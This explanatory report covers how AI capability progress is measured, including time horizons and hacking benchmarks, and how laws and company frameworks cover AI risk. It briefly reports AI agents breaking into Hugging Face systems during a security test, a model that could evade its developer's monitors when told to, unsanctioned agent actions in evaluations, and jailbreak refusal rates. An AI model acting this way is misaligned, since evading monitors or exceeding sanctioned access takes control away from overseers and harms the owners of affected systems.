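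Faster coding alone could not produce such a gain. Thomas Kwa, also at METR, has estimated the benefit of faster coding using a bottleneck argument like Amdahl's, though he notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. If coding takes half of researchers' time and everything else takes as long as before, even instant coding can only double their output. By the same formula, a tenfold gain requires AI to speed up at least 90% of the work. If Cotra's estimate is right, AI must also help with tasks such as choosing experiments and interpreting results.

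Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own work in October. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that its AI research process as a whole had not sped up significantly, although AI was taking over some parts of the work, with people still involved.

Amdahl's law would predict Google's result if the parts that AI took over had needed only a small share of the total time. The two companies may also differ in how they use AI, or in how well their measurements detect a change.

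Cotra warns that if the acceleration feeds on itself, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In the extreme case, where the rate of growth rises in proportion to ability A, progress follows

dA/dt = k × A²

and A becomes infinite after a finite time. Genewein and colleagues call lasting growth of this kind a strong assumption, because natural systems usually run into limits long before that point. Nobody knows where those limits are for AI research. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, Lorica reports, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

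Faster AI research would also help some fields much sooner than others. Mathematics and software could benefit almost immediately, because computers can do and check most of the work. Medicine would gain better drug candidates, but testing them could still require clinical trials that follow patients for two years.

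## How can progress in one field be tracked once machines pass the best people?

Experts can tell that a machine beats them, but often they can't tell by how much. Researchers then have to rank machines against one another, check the machines' results against facts, or measure how much time and money the machines need to reach a fixed goal. Such measures show very fast progress in hacking, although many of the tests are now too easy for the models. None of these measures works well for business strategy or long-term policy.

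### When experts can no longer do the grading

David Manheim's *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* uses chess to illustrate the problem. In 1970, a researcher could have measured chess programs by asking grandmasters to grade their moves, and for decades the programs with the best grades would also have been the strongest. By the late 1990s, the moves that grandmasters preferred weren't always the ones that won, so their grades could have penalized a program for playing better than the grandmasters did.

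Something similar could happen in medicine, where researchers often test AI on cases that experts have already labelled. Suppose experts find cancer in 50 of 1,000 scans, and a new system finds the same 50 plus 5 that no expert can see. The test counts the extra 5 as false alarms, so the system scores lower than one that finds only the 50. Doctors could learn whether those 5 patients had cancer by following them for a year or more, but Manheim doubts that anyone would check.

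Progress in treatment is even harder to track. If a system recommends an unusual drug and the doctor rejects the advice, nobody learns whether the drug would have worked. A randomized trial could settle the question, but a hospital would have to test a treatment its own doctors thought was wrong.

Even a test with undisputed answers, such as a mathematics contest, can't show whether the best models are slightly better than the best people or far ahead once they all get full marks.

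### Measures that don't need a human judge

Chess avoids the problem because programs can play each other. The Elo formula, which predicts a player's score from a gap in ratings, also works in reverse, so researchers can calculate the gap from a result:

d = 400 × log₁₀(E / (1 − E))

where d is the player's rating lead and E is its average score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½.

If a new chess engine scores 64% against the previous version, its Elo rating is about 100 points higher. If ten new versions in a row each gain 100 points, the Elo formula predicts that the original engine would score only about one point in 317 games against the last of them. This calculation uses only game results, so nobody has to understand the moves. According to Manheim, we know from such rankings that engines took about a decade after Deep Blue to get far beyond the best grandmasters.

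However, a rating depends on which opponents a system has played. KataGo's rating did not show the weakness that let an amateur beat it. Some websites use similar formulas to rank chatbots, based on people's votes for the better of two answers. These ratings become less informative once voters can't tell which answer is better.

Other fields have no contest but have results that anyone can check. A computer can verify a proof that no mathematician had found, and running an exploit shows whether it takes control of a program. Accident rates provide a similar check on self-driving cars. Manheim considers these cars already safer than human drivers, but they obey the speed limit, so nobody learns whether they would be safe at much higher speeds.

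Time and cost can distinguish two systems that both succeed every time. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had identical success rates in AISI's Zero Energy test, but according to Constantin's figures, the newer model's median run took about a third of the time and cost 61% less.

The same idea works for people who use AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot study in which participants had eight hours to speed up a script for training a model. METR randomly assigned each person one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This comparison measures time, so it doesn't require an expert judge, but it covers a single task, and the speed-up could be quite different on another.

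| Field | Can machines compete? | Can anyone check the result? | Is there a fixed result to time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mathematical proof | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Hacking | Yes, attackers against defenders | Yes | Yes |
| Reading scans | No | Yes, but often much later | Partly |
| Business strategy, long-term policy | Not in a repeatable way | Rarely | No |
| Judging philosophical arguments | No | No | No |

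In the last two rows, people's opinions are usually the only measure, which is good enough while the models are clearly behind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If a model overtook the people who grade it, its scores might level off or fall, and the graders could mistake this for a lack of progress.

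### The jaggedness index

Researchers can also measure a model's lead in units of human variation. Morris and colleagues do this in their 2026 paper on jaggedness, which converts the score on each task to

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the model's score, μ is the average human score, and σ is the standard deviation of human scores, a measure of how widely they vary. A model with a z of 2 is two standard deviations above the human average. Morris and colleagues then clip z to a range such as −3 to 3. Otherwise one extreme score could dominate the results, and a task that no person can do could produce an infinite value.

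The list of z values is the model's jaggedness profile. Its jaggedness index, J, is their standard deviation:

J = √( Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² / N )

where N is the number of tasks and z̄ is the average z. A model that is equally far above people on every task has a J of 0, and so does one that is equally far below.

The paper's example uses a mathematics contest with 15 questions and a set of visual puzzles.

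| | Mathematics | z | Visual puzzles | z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human average (standard deviation) | 6.24 (3.5) | 0 | 64.2% (22.8) | 0 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 0.91 |

For Gemini 2.5 Pro in mathematics, z is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99. With two tasks, J is half the distance between the z values. That gives (1.99 + 1.02) / 2 ≈ 1.50 for the older model and (2.29 − 0.47) / 2 = 0.91 for the newer one, so Gemini appears to have become more capable and more even across the two tasks.

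Part of that change comes from the tests. A perfect score gives a z of only 2.50 in the mathematics contest, which left Gemini 2.5 Pro little room to improve, and 1.57 on the puzzles. A model that answered everything correctly would therefore have a J of 0.47, as if it were still better at mathematics. The human comparison groups also differ, because the mathematics scores come from contestants, whom the paper treats as experts.

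Two tasks are also too few to describe a model. If Gemini 3 Pro had scored two standard deviations below the human average on a third test, its J would have been 1.76 instead of 0.91. Morris and colleagues present the calculation to illustrate the method and don't endorse these particular tests.

Clipping also hides growth beyond the best people. Suppose a model is 4 standard deviations above people at hacking and level with them at planning. With a limit of 3, its z values are 3 and 0, and J is 1.5. Its successor is 10 standard deviations above people at hacking and 1 above them at planning. Its clipped values are 3 and 1, so J falls to 1.0. Without the limit, J would have risen from 2.0 to 4.5. Someone watching the index would conclude that the successor's abilities were more even, even though hacking had improved much more than planning.

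Morris and colleagues suggest tying the limit to a meaningful level, such as the 99.9th percentile of people. That makes the limit easier to interpret, but all performance above it still counts as equal. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes reporting the share of people a system outperforms, which can't go above 100%. It also warns that even a good sample of people is unlikely to include the full range of human ability.

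The index is therefore better for describing a model's overall mix of strengths and weaknesses than for tracking its strongest skill. Tracking only its weakest skill would be worse because, as Coey (2026) points out in *On Jaggedness*, by the time a very uneven model matches people at what it does worst, it will be far beyond them at other things.

### Time horizons

A *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. It can keep rising after a model has mastered short tasks, because researchers can add longer ones. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the usual method:

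1. Skilled professionals attempt a set of tasks in software, machine learning and security, and METR records how long their successful attempts take. It estimates some times without a full trial.
2. A model attempts each task six times.
3. Researchers fit a curve to the model's chance of success as tasks get longer.
4. They find the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80% for a stricter measure.

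The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of human time, which one can write as

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and b is 1, the model has a 50% chance at a four-hour task, 33% at an eight-hour task and 80% at a one-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore one hour.

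A four-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and AI agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. A model with that horizon can still fail at some four-hour tasks. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are new to each task, so their times are closer to those of a new employee than to those of someone who knows the project.

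The method still measures tasks by how long they take people, so it stops working when no person can complete a task. Researchers can only guess how long such a task would take a person.

### How fast horizons are growing

If a horizon doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/D) in a year. That factor is about 2.8 when the doubling time is eight months and 8 when it is four months.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models in METR's November 2026 update could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks they could complete was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. METR combines software, machine learning and security tasks, so these figures don't measure hacking alone.

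AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures hacking alone. It tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with an 80% success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than either trend predicted.

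Two other studies applied METR's method to hacking, using the 50% level. Peters (2025) gave models a single attempt at each task. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a later study by the firm Lyptus Research, which worked with ten security professionals.

| Study | Field | Longest horizon reported | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
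| METR, November 2026 | Software, machine learning and security | About a working week | 3.6 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking | – | 4.7 months |
| Peters, mid-2025 | Hacking | 6 minutes | 5 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Hacking | About 3 hours | 5.7 months since 2024 |

The doubling times are much closer to one another than the horizons are. One reason is that horizons depend heavily on how much computing a model may use, so a horizon means little unless that amount is also given. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and Lyptus Research set the limit at 2 million. When Lyptus reran one model's failed tasks with 10 million, the model's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*.

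Errors in the human times have a similar effect. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon doubles, but the months between doublings stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, while a plausible error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR gave its harder tasks to its faster professionals, that could distort the trend too, but this possibility remains untested.

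A tenfold increase in task length does not always add the same amount of difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A short burst of growth may mean only that models have reached a range where longer tasks are not much harder.

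Horizons also vary between fields. METR estimated in 2025 that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at its screen than for software tasks. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

### How models used up the hacking tests

A benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) stops being useful when the best models solve nearly all of it. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Stanford University's AI Index on tests "intended to be challenging for years" that models exhausted within months. David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, said his company's AI agents had beaten every public hacking benchmark within four weeks.

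The highest achievable score on a benchmark can be below 100%. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examines CyberGym, a test in which models try to crash programs using descriptions of 1,507 known flaws. About 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the right flaw, so even a perfect model would score about 95%. Near that limit, a difference of a point or two may be due to chance.

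AISI had the same problem with its own tasks. Only six of them take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 always completed five, and it completed the sixth after AISI removed the token limit. AISI keeps the limit partly because models succeed so often without it that the institute can't calculate a horizon.

Fitting the curve requires failures as well as successes. If a high jumper clears every bar, the judges know only that the jumper's limit is above the highest one. The Decoder reports that METR's estimate for an early version of Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. In January METR (2026) disclosed that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving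 rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the November update, which added much longer and more open-ended tasks.

Newer hacking tests try to be hard enough that the best models can still improve their scores. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. It awards up to 16 points for each, depending on how much control the model gains, so it can distinguish two models that both fall short of full control. ExploitGym has 898 real flaws, but its developers think only 60% to 70% of them allow full control, so Epoch treats a score of about 65% as perfect. CyScenarioBench, from the company Irregular, requires the model to carry out an attack from start to finish. In June the best score Epoch listed for it was 36.7%, by Claude Mythos 5.

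Harder tests may not last long, as AISI found with Zero Energy, a network that took five months to build. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, a similar test that matches the best model when work begins will be too easy by the time it is ready.

Real software provides new problems indefinitely but has no answer key. If a model finds 40 flaws in a program, the program might contain 45 or 4,000. One way to estimate the total is to have two models search separately. If one finds n₁ flaws, the other finds n₂, and m appear on both lists, the total is roughly

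n₁ × n₂ / m

If one model finds 100 flaws, another finds 80, and 40 of these are the same, the estimated total is 200 (100 × 80 ÷ 40), of which the models have found 140. Biologists use this method to count wild animals. It assumes that the searches are independent, so the estimate will be too low if both models find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones.

### Could anyone have predicted Mythos Preview?

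People disagree about whether Mythos Preview was a leap or the next step in a steady trend. The answer depends on which skill, which version of the model and which trend they consider.

Epoch combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can exploit a flaw, into a single index. The version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to its partners in April was about seven months ahead of the index's trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. If models' time horizon (the length of the tasks they can complete) doubled every 4.7 months, a seven-month lead would make it about 2.8 times as long as expected.

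Some early comparisons found little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Epoch explains that some used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview and others used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum. METR's estimate also came from an early version. AISI calculates that including this estimate shortens the doubling time in METR's software data only from 4.2 to 4.0 months, so the model was close to the trend on that measure.

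The evidence is less clear on finding flaws than on exploiting them. Across 21 major organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, and an older model with the same budget might also have found many of these flaws. Epoch thinks Mythos Preview's main advantages in finding flaws are fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter. Giving old and new models the same budget to search the same code would help settle the question.

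Mythos Preview was well ahead in writing exploits, but it did not clearly depart from the trend in general software work. AISI could not tell whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

Forecasts based on past trends have been useful but too cautious. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at around 12 hours, and by March she thought her forecast was much too low, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR's November estimate of about a working week is close to her upper figure of 40 hours, although METR had changed its tasks by then.

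A single result can also be too imprecise to prove much. The confidence interval for the Opus 4.6 estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours, and Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy".

A forecaster could reasonably have predicted that models would become much better at hacking in 2026, but not that one particular model would be seven months early. Trends can also be identified only for skills that someone has been testing. AISI had tracked hacking since 2023, so it could quickly recognize an unusual result.

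### What outsiders can't see

Public measurements usually begin when a company releases a model. METR publishes time horizons only for public models and can't test them all. For part of 2026, its list had no estimate for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. Models also change during development. AISI found that a later version of Mythos Preview could complete a simulated attack that earlier versions could not. An outside tester's results for one version may therefore underestimate the next, even if both have the same name.

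Access to a company's internal data helps in tracking progress, but the public may not see the evidence. METR disclosed that much of what Anthropic redacted from its report had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't judge which is right.

Open-weight models let independent researchers see, after a delay, what closed models can do. AISI found that GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model at hacking at the time of the tests, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. That delay doesn't include the time a company has a closed model before releasing it.

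A company may also publish a success rate without the number of attempts, the computing budget or the amount of human help. Two models with the same score could differ a hundredfold in price, which would greatly affect how many people could use the ability.

Records of incidents are incomplete too. Victims may not know that someone has broken in, and a developer that finds misuse may not publish it. Reports can also rise when the number of attacks doesn't. If 200 attacks occur each year and the share that victims report goes from 10% to 20%, the public count doubles from 20 to 40.

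The largest gap may be between performance on tests and performance in ordinary work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that neither model met Epoch's standard for its own employees, although they had the two highest scores on Epoch's general index.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark results with data that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal use of AI. Extrapolating from benchmarks, Naam estimates that the best models had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September. The companies' data imply real horizons of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, so the benchmark estimate is 133 and 177 times as long, respectively.

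The gap is probably real, because benchmark tasks have clear instructions and results that a computer can score. Its size is uncertain, partly because Naam had to convert scores on a general index into horizons. Some requests in real work may also be impossible. If more than a fifth were impossible at every task length, even a perfect model would have no 80% horizon.

Naam wants other companies, especially Anthropic, to publish similar data. The data would be comparable only if each company reported how long each task would take a person, how often the model succeeded and who judged the result. Even then, success rates for a company's own staff would be weak evidence of what a criminal could do with the same model.

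## What do existing laws and company rules cover?

Existing rules cover the largest general-purpose models and some sensitive uses of AI, such as medical devices. But a small specialist model with a dangerous ability can fall outside nearly all of them. Every rule has a trigger, the fact that makes it apply, and lawmakers and companies mostly use four kinds of trigger.

| Trigger | Example | What it can miss |
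|---|---|---|
| Use | The EU's list of high-risk uses | A use that lawmakers didn't foresee |
| Size or generality | California's computing threshold | A small model with one dangerous skill |
| Measured ability | OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking | An ability that nobody tests |
| Harmful result | Lawsuits and incident reports | Harm that nobody can trace or repair |

### Rules based on use

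The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans some uses of AI and classes others as high-risk. These include screening job applicants, deciding who gets a school place and keeping power grids running safely. AI also counts as high-risk when it is part of certain products regulated by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Developers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, make the systems accurate enough and let a person oversee them.

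Those duties have not yet begun. In July 2026 an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them by 16 months for the listed uses, to 2 December 2027, and by 12 months for regulated products, to 2 August 2028, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the amendment did not change the rules already in force and raised the number of banned practices from eight to ten.

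Two new bans took effect on 2 December 2026. One covers "nudification" apps, which generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent, and the other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Nobody may sell such a system, put it into service or use it, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

The nudification ban forbids a single function, however well an app performs it. This approach works because nudification has almost no legitimate use. A similar ban on finding software flaws would stop criminals, but it would also stop organisations like Mozilla, which used Mythos Preview to fix flaws in Firefox.

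A list of uses can cover only those lawmakers thought of. The EU AI Act's list includes AI that helps run a power grid but not AI used to attack one. The Act also exempts systems built solely for military purposes or scientific research.

Many other governments have the same gap. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines the EU and 19 countries that have no developer of the most advanced models. Prohibitions there address how people use a system almost four times as often as what the system can do. Schwab and colleagues warn that enforcement can therefore begin only after harm occurs.

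### Autonomous weapons

The EU AI Act exempts military systems, so any rules for them have to come from elsewhere. The Science Diplomat reports in "U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty" (November 2026) that governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after more than a decade of discussion. Experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States and Russia have resisted binding rules. The conference works by consensus, so a few governments can block a strong text.

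The laws of war apply to every weapon, with or without AI. They require an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians and take precautions to avoid killing civilians.

The new rules will depend heavily on how governments define an autonomous weapon. A common definition is a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human action. Maven suggests targets for people to approve, so it could fall outside this definition even when they have only minutes to review each one.

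### Rules based on size

A rule based on size can apply before anyone knows what a model can do or how people will use it. The usual measure is the number of arithmetic operations needed to train the model, which is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of pieces of training data, such as fragments of words or letters of DNA.

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Status |
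|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | 10²⁵ | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force since January 2026 |
| US executive order of 2023, most models | 10²⁶ | Ended January 2025 |
| US executive order of 2023, models trained mainly on biological sequences | 10²³ | Ended January 2025 |

In the EU, the developer of a general-purpose model above the threshold must test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Size therefore determines who has to measure their models' abilities.

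California's law requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and to publish a summary of their risk assessments before they release a powerful new model. Anthropic, which supported the law, says the law also protects whistleblowers and that companies can be fined for breaking their published commitments. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is a small sum for these companies.

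The main advantage of a computing threshold is that a developer can calculate how much computing a model will use before training begins, whereas ability tests need a working model. The main drawback is that the threshold can miss specialist models, which can be powerful in their own field with far less computing.

President Biden's 2023 order tried to correct for this. Developers had to tell the government about their training plans and safety tests if a model crossed a threshold, and the threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower than for others. Evo 2, the DNA model, has 40 billion parameters and trained on about nine trillion base pairs, so

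C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴

Evo 2's training compute is about 20 times the order's biological threshold, but less than a quarter of the EU's threshold and about 2% of California's. The model came out in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order.

The EU's rules for general-purpose models would probably not cover Evo 2 even if it were much larger, because they apply only to models that show "significant generality" and can perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

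The lower threshold also left some models out. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 300 billion base pairs takes only about 1.3 × 10²² operations, an eighth of the 2023 threshold. A threshold low enough to cover that model would also cover a lot of harmless research.

Computing thresholds also go out of date as training becomes more efficient. If the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, a developer could match a 10²⁶-operation model four years later with about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Partly for such reasons, Anthropic (2026) has proposed a law that would cover models according to their abilities, with additional thresholds for developers' revenue and spending.

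### The federal test for hacking ability

The nearest federal successor to the 2023 order covers models based on what they can do. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that told agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking skills and decide what result would make a model a "covered frontier model". The deadline was 1 August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

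The director of the National Security Agency decides which models meet the standard, but that decision doesn't give the government power to block a release. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) notes that the order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licences. Developers can choose to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release, as Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) explains.

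Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass the test, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the threshold is sensible. The test covers only hacking, so it doesn't apply to a biological model like Evo 2.

### Company thresholds for biology and hacking

Companies' rules for themselves are the most detailed rules based on what an AI system can do. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability in one field at which a developer must add safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that every member company has published a framework that lists advanced cyber threats as a key risk, but that the thresholds are hard to set and evaluate.

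The table simplifies the thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which Google DeepMind uses.

| Company | Biological threshold | Hacking threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | Helps a novice create a known threat | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws |
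| OpenAI, "Critical" | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without people, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| Anthropic | Greatly helps people with basic technical training make and use a known type of weapon; at a higher level, replaces the rare experts needed for a new one | None in this policy |
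| Google DeepMind | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |

OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, which tests can at least partly measure. Google's also require an estimate of how much harm would follow, which depends on how attackers and defenders behave. Two careful people could therefore agree on a model's abilities and still disagree about whether it had crossed one of Google's thresholds.

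Anthropic's higher biological threshold concerns a skilled team with millions of dollars. A model crosses it if it can replace an expert whose skills perhaps only hundreds of people in the world have. A single ability adds most to the danger when such a team uses it.

It is surprising that Anthropic's policy has no hacking threshold, since the company had withheld Mythos Preview from general release three months before this version took effect. A company can evidently act without a written threshold, but outsiders then have no stated standard to hold it to. California's law partly fills this gap, because Anthropic's separate framework for complying with it sorts hacking and other dangerous abilities into tiers.

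### What companies promise to do

Crossing a threshold doesn't always oblige a company to stop. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic once committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Since February 2026, its policy has separated what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it doesn't promise to follow the industry recommendations if other companies don't. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace.

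Google makes a similar allowance. If another company has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that releasing its own would add little risk. If every company follows this reasoning, the weakest safeguards on the market can become the standard, even though the reasoning is sound for each company on its own.

Companies can also rewrite their rules. Anthropic's policy has had nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Some revisions are improvements, because a threshold set before anyone understood the danger may be in the wrong place. But it is a problem that the company bound by the rules also decides when to change them. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of Google's latest version, supports several of its changes but criticises it for relying on the company's own judgement with little outside accountability.

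GovAI describes these voluntary rules as a foundation for the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which is due to take effect in January 2027.

### OpenAI's first "Critical" rating

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI applied its highest hacking threshold, Critical, for the first time. Its framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as before release, and requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough. When OpenAI published that rule in 2025, a critic pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the company had not yet specified them.

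| Date (2026) | What OpenAI announced or did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announces that it can't rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in its coming model, Astra |
| 18 August | Reports a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarts the large run |
| 1 September | Confirms that Astra is Critical |
| 3 September | Releases the model as GPT-6 Astra |

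The evidence for the rating was strong. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test in which Astra had to exploit 20 recently disclosed flaws in the program that runs JavaScript in Chrome. It also found and used two flaws nobody had reported. In another test, it built an attack that took control of a computer when a well-protected browser opened a file.

According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI isolated risky work from the internet and began monitoring all use of Astra with tools. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI also limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking skills at first.

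It is hard to tell how much of this the threshold caused, because OpenAI was also responding to an incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face systems during a security test. OpenAI still continued some development, with smaller-scale training under stricter controls.

The safeguards still have weaknesses. In tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters might have stopped the remaining requests, about one in twelve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to.

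The threshold led OpenAI to delay a valuable product and spend heavily on controls. But OpenAI also decided which safeguards were sufficient and whether it had met its own standard, and it released the model 27 days after the first warning.

### Rules based on harmful results

An advantage of liability law over the other kinds of rule is that nobody has to foresee the danger. If an AI system injures someone, a court can order compensation even if the system is small and its use isn't on any list. New EU rules will make such claims easier for products sold from 9 December 2026. They treat software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person has to prove that it was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless.

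Liability works less well for catastrophes, because a company can't pay out more than it has. If an accident with probability p would cause harm H, and the company's assets are A, the company's expected cost is

p × min(H, A)

Suppose a company worth $5 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the company can expect to pay only $5 million, so it has too little financial reason to prevent the accident. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Victims of an AI-assisted break-in may also never learn which model the attacker used.

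Incident reporting can help before a disaster if people learn from smaller failures. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and New York's law will generally allow 72 hours. However, Schwab and colleagues describe three gaps that recur in the rules they studied:

- no way to add up related incidents that are too small to report separately
- no duty to report near misses
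- no way to escalate a case because the harm would be irreversible

The first gap could leave a very large loss uncovered. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with the California and EU rules, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. If criminals used a model to attack 200 hospitals and each hospital lost $10 million, the total would be $2 billion, but each attack would reach only 1% of the financial threshold. The law might apply only if the 200 attacks counted as one incident.

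Near misses do happen. Schwab and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents in ten evaluation runs. The institute published an account of these actions, but other testers might not disclose the near misses they find.

### Three systems under the four triggers

No single trigger covers all three of the systems below.

| Trigger | Diagnostic system | General-purpose model with exceptional hacking skill | Small open-weight biological model |
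|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Caught | Mostly missed | Mostly missed |
| Size | Missed, unless it runs on a large model | Caught | Missed |
| Ability | No danger threshold, but regulators check accuracy | Caught if the developer has a threshold | Usually missed |
| Result | Caught if someone can prove the cause | Caught if someone can trace the attack | The attacker is liable, the developer probably not |

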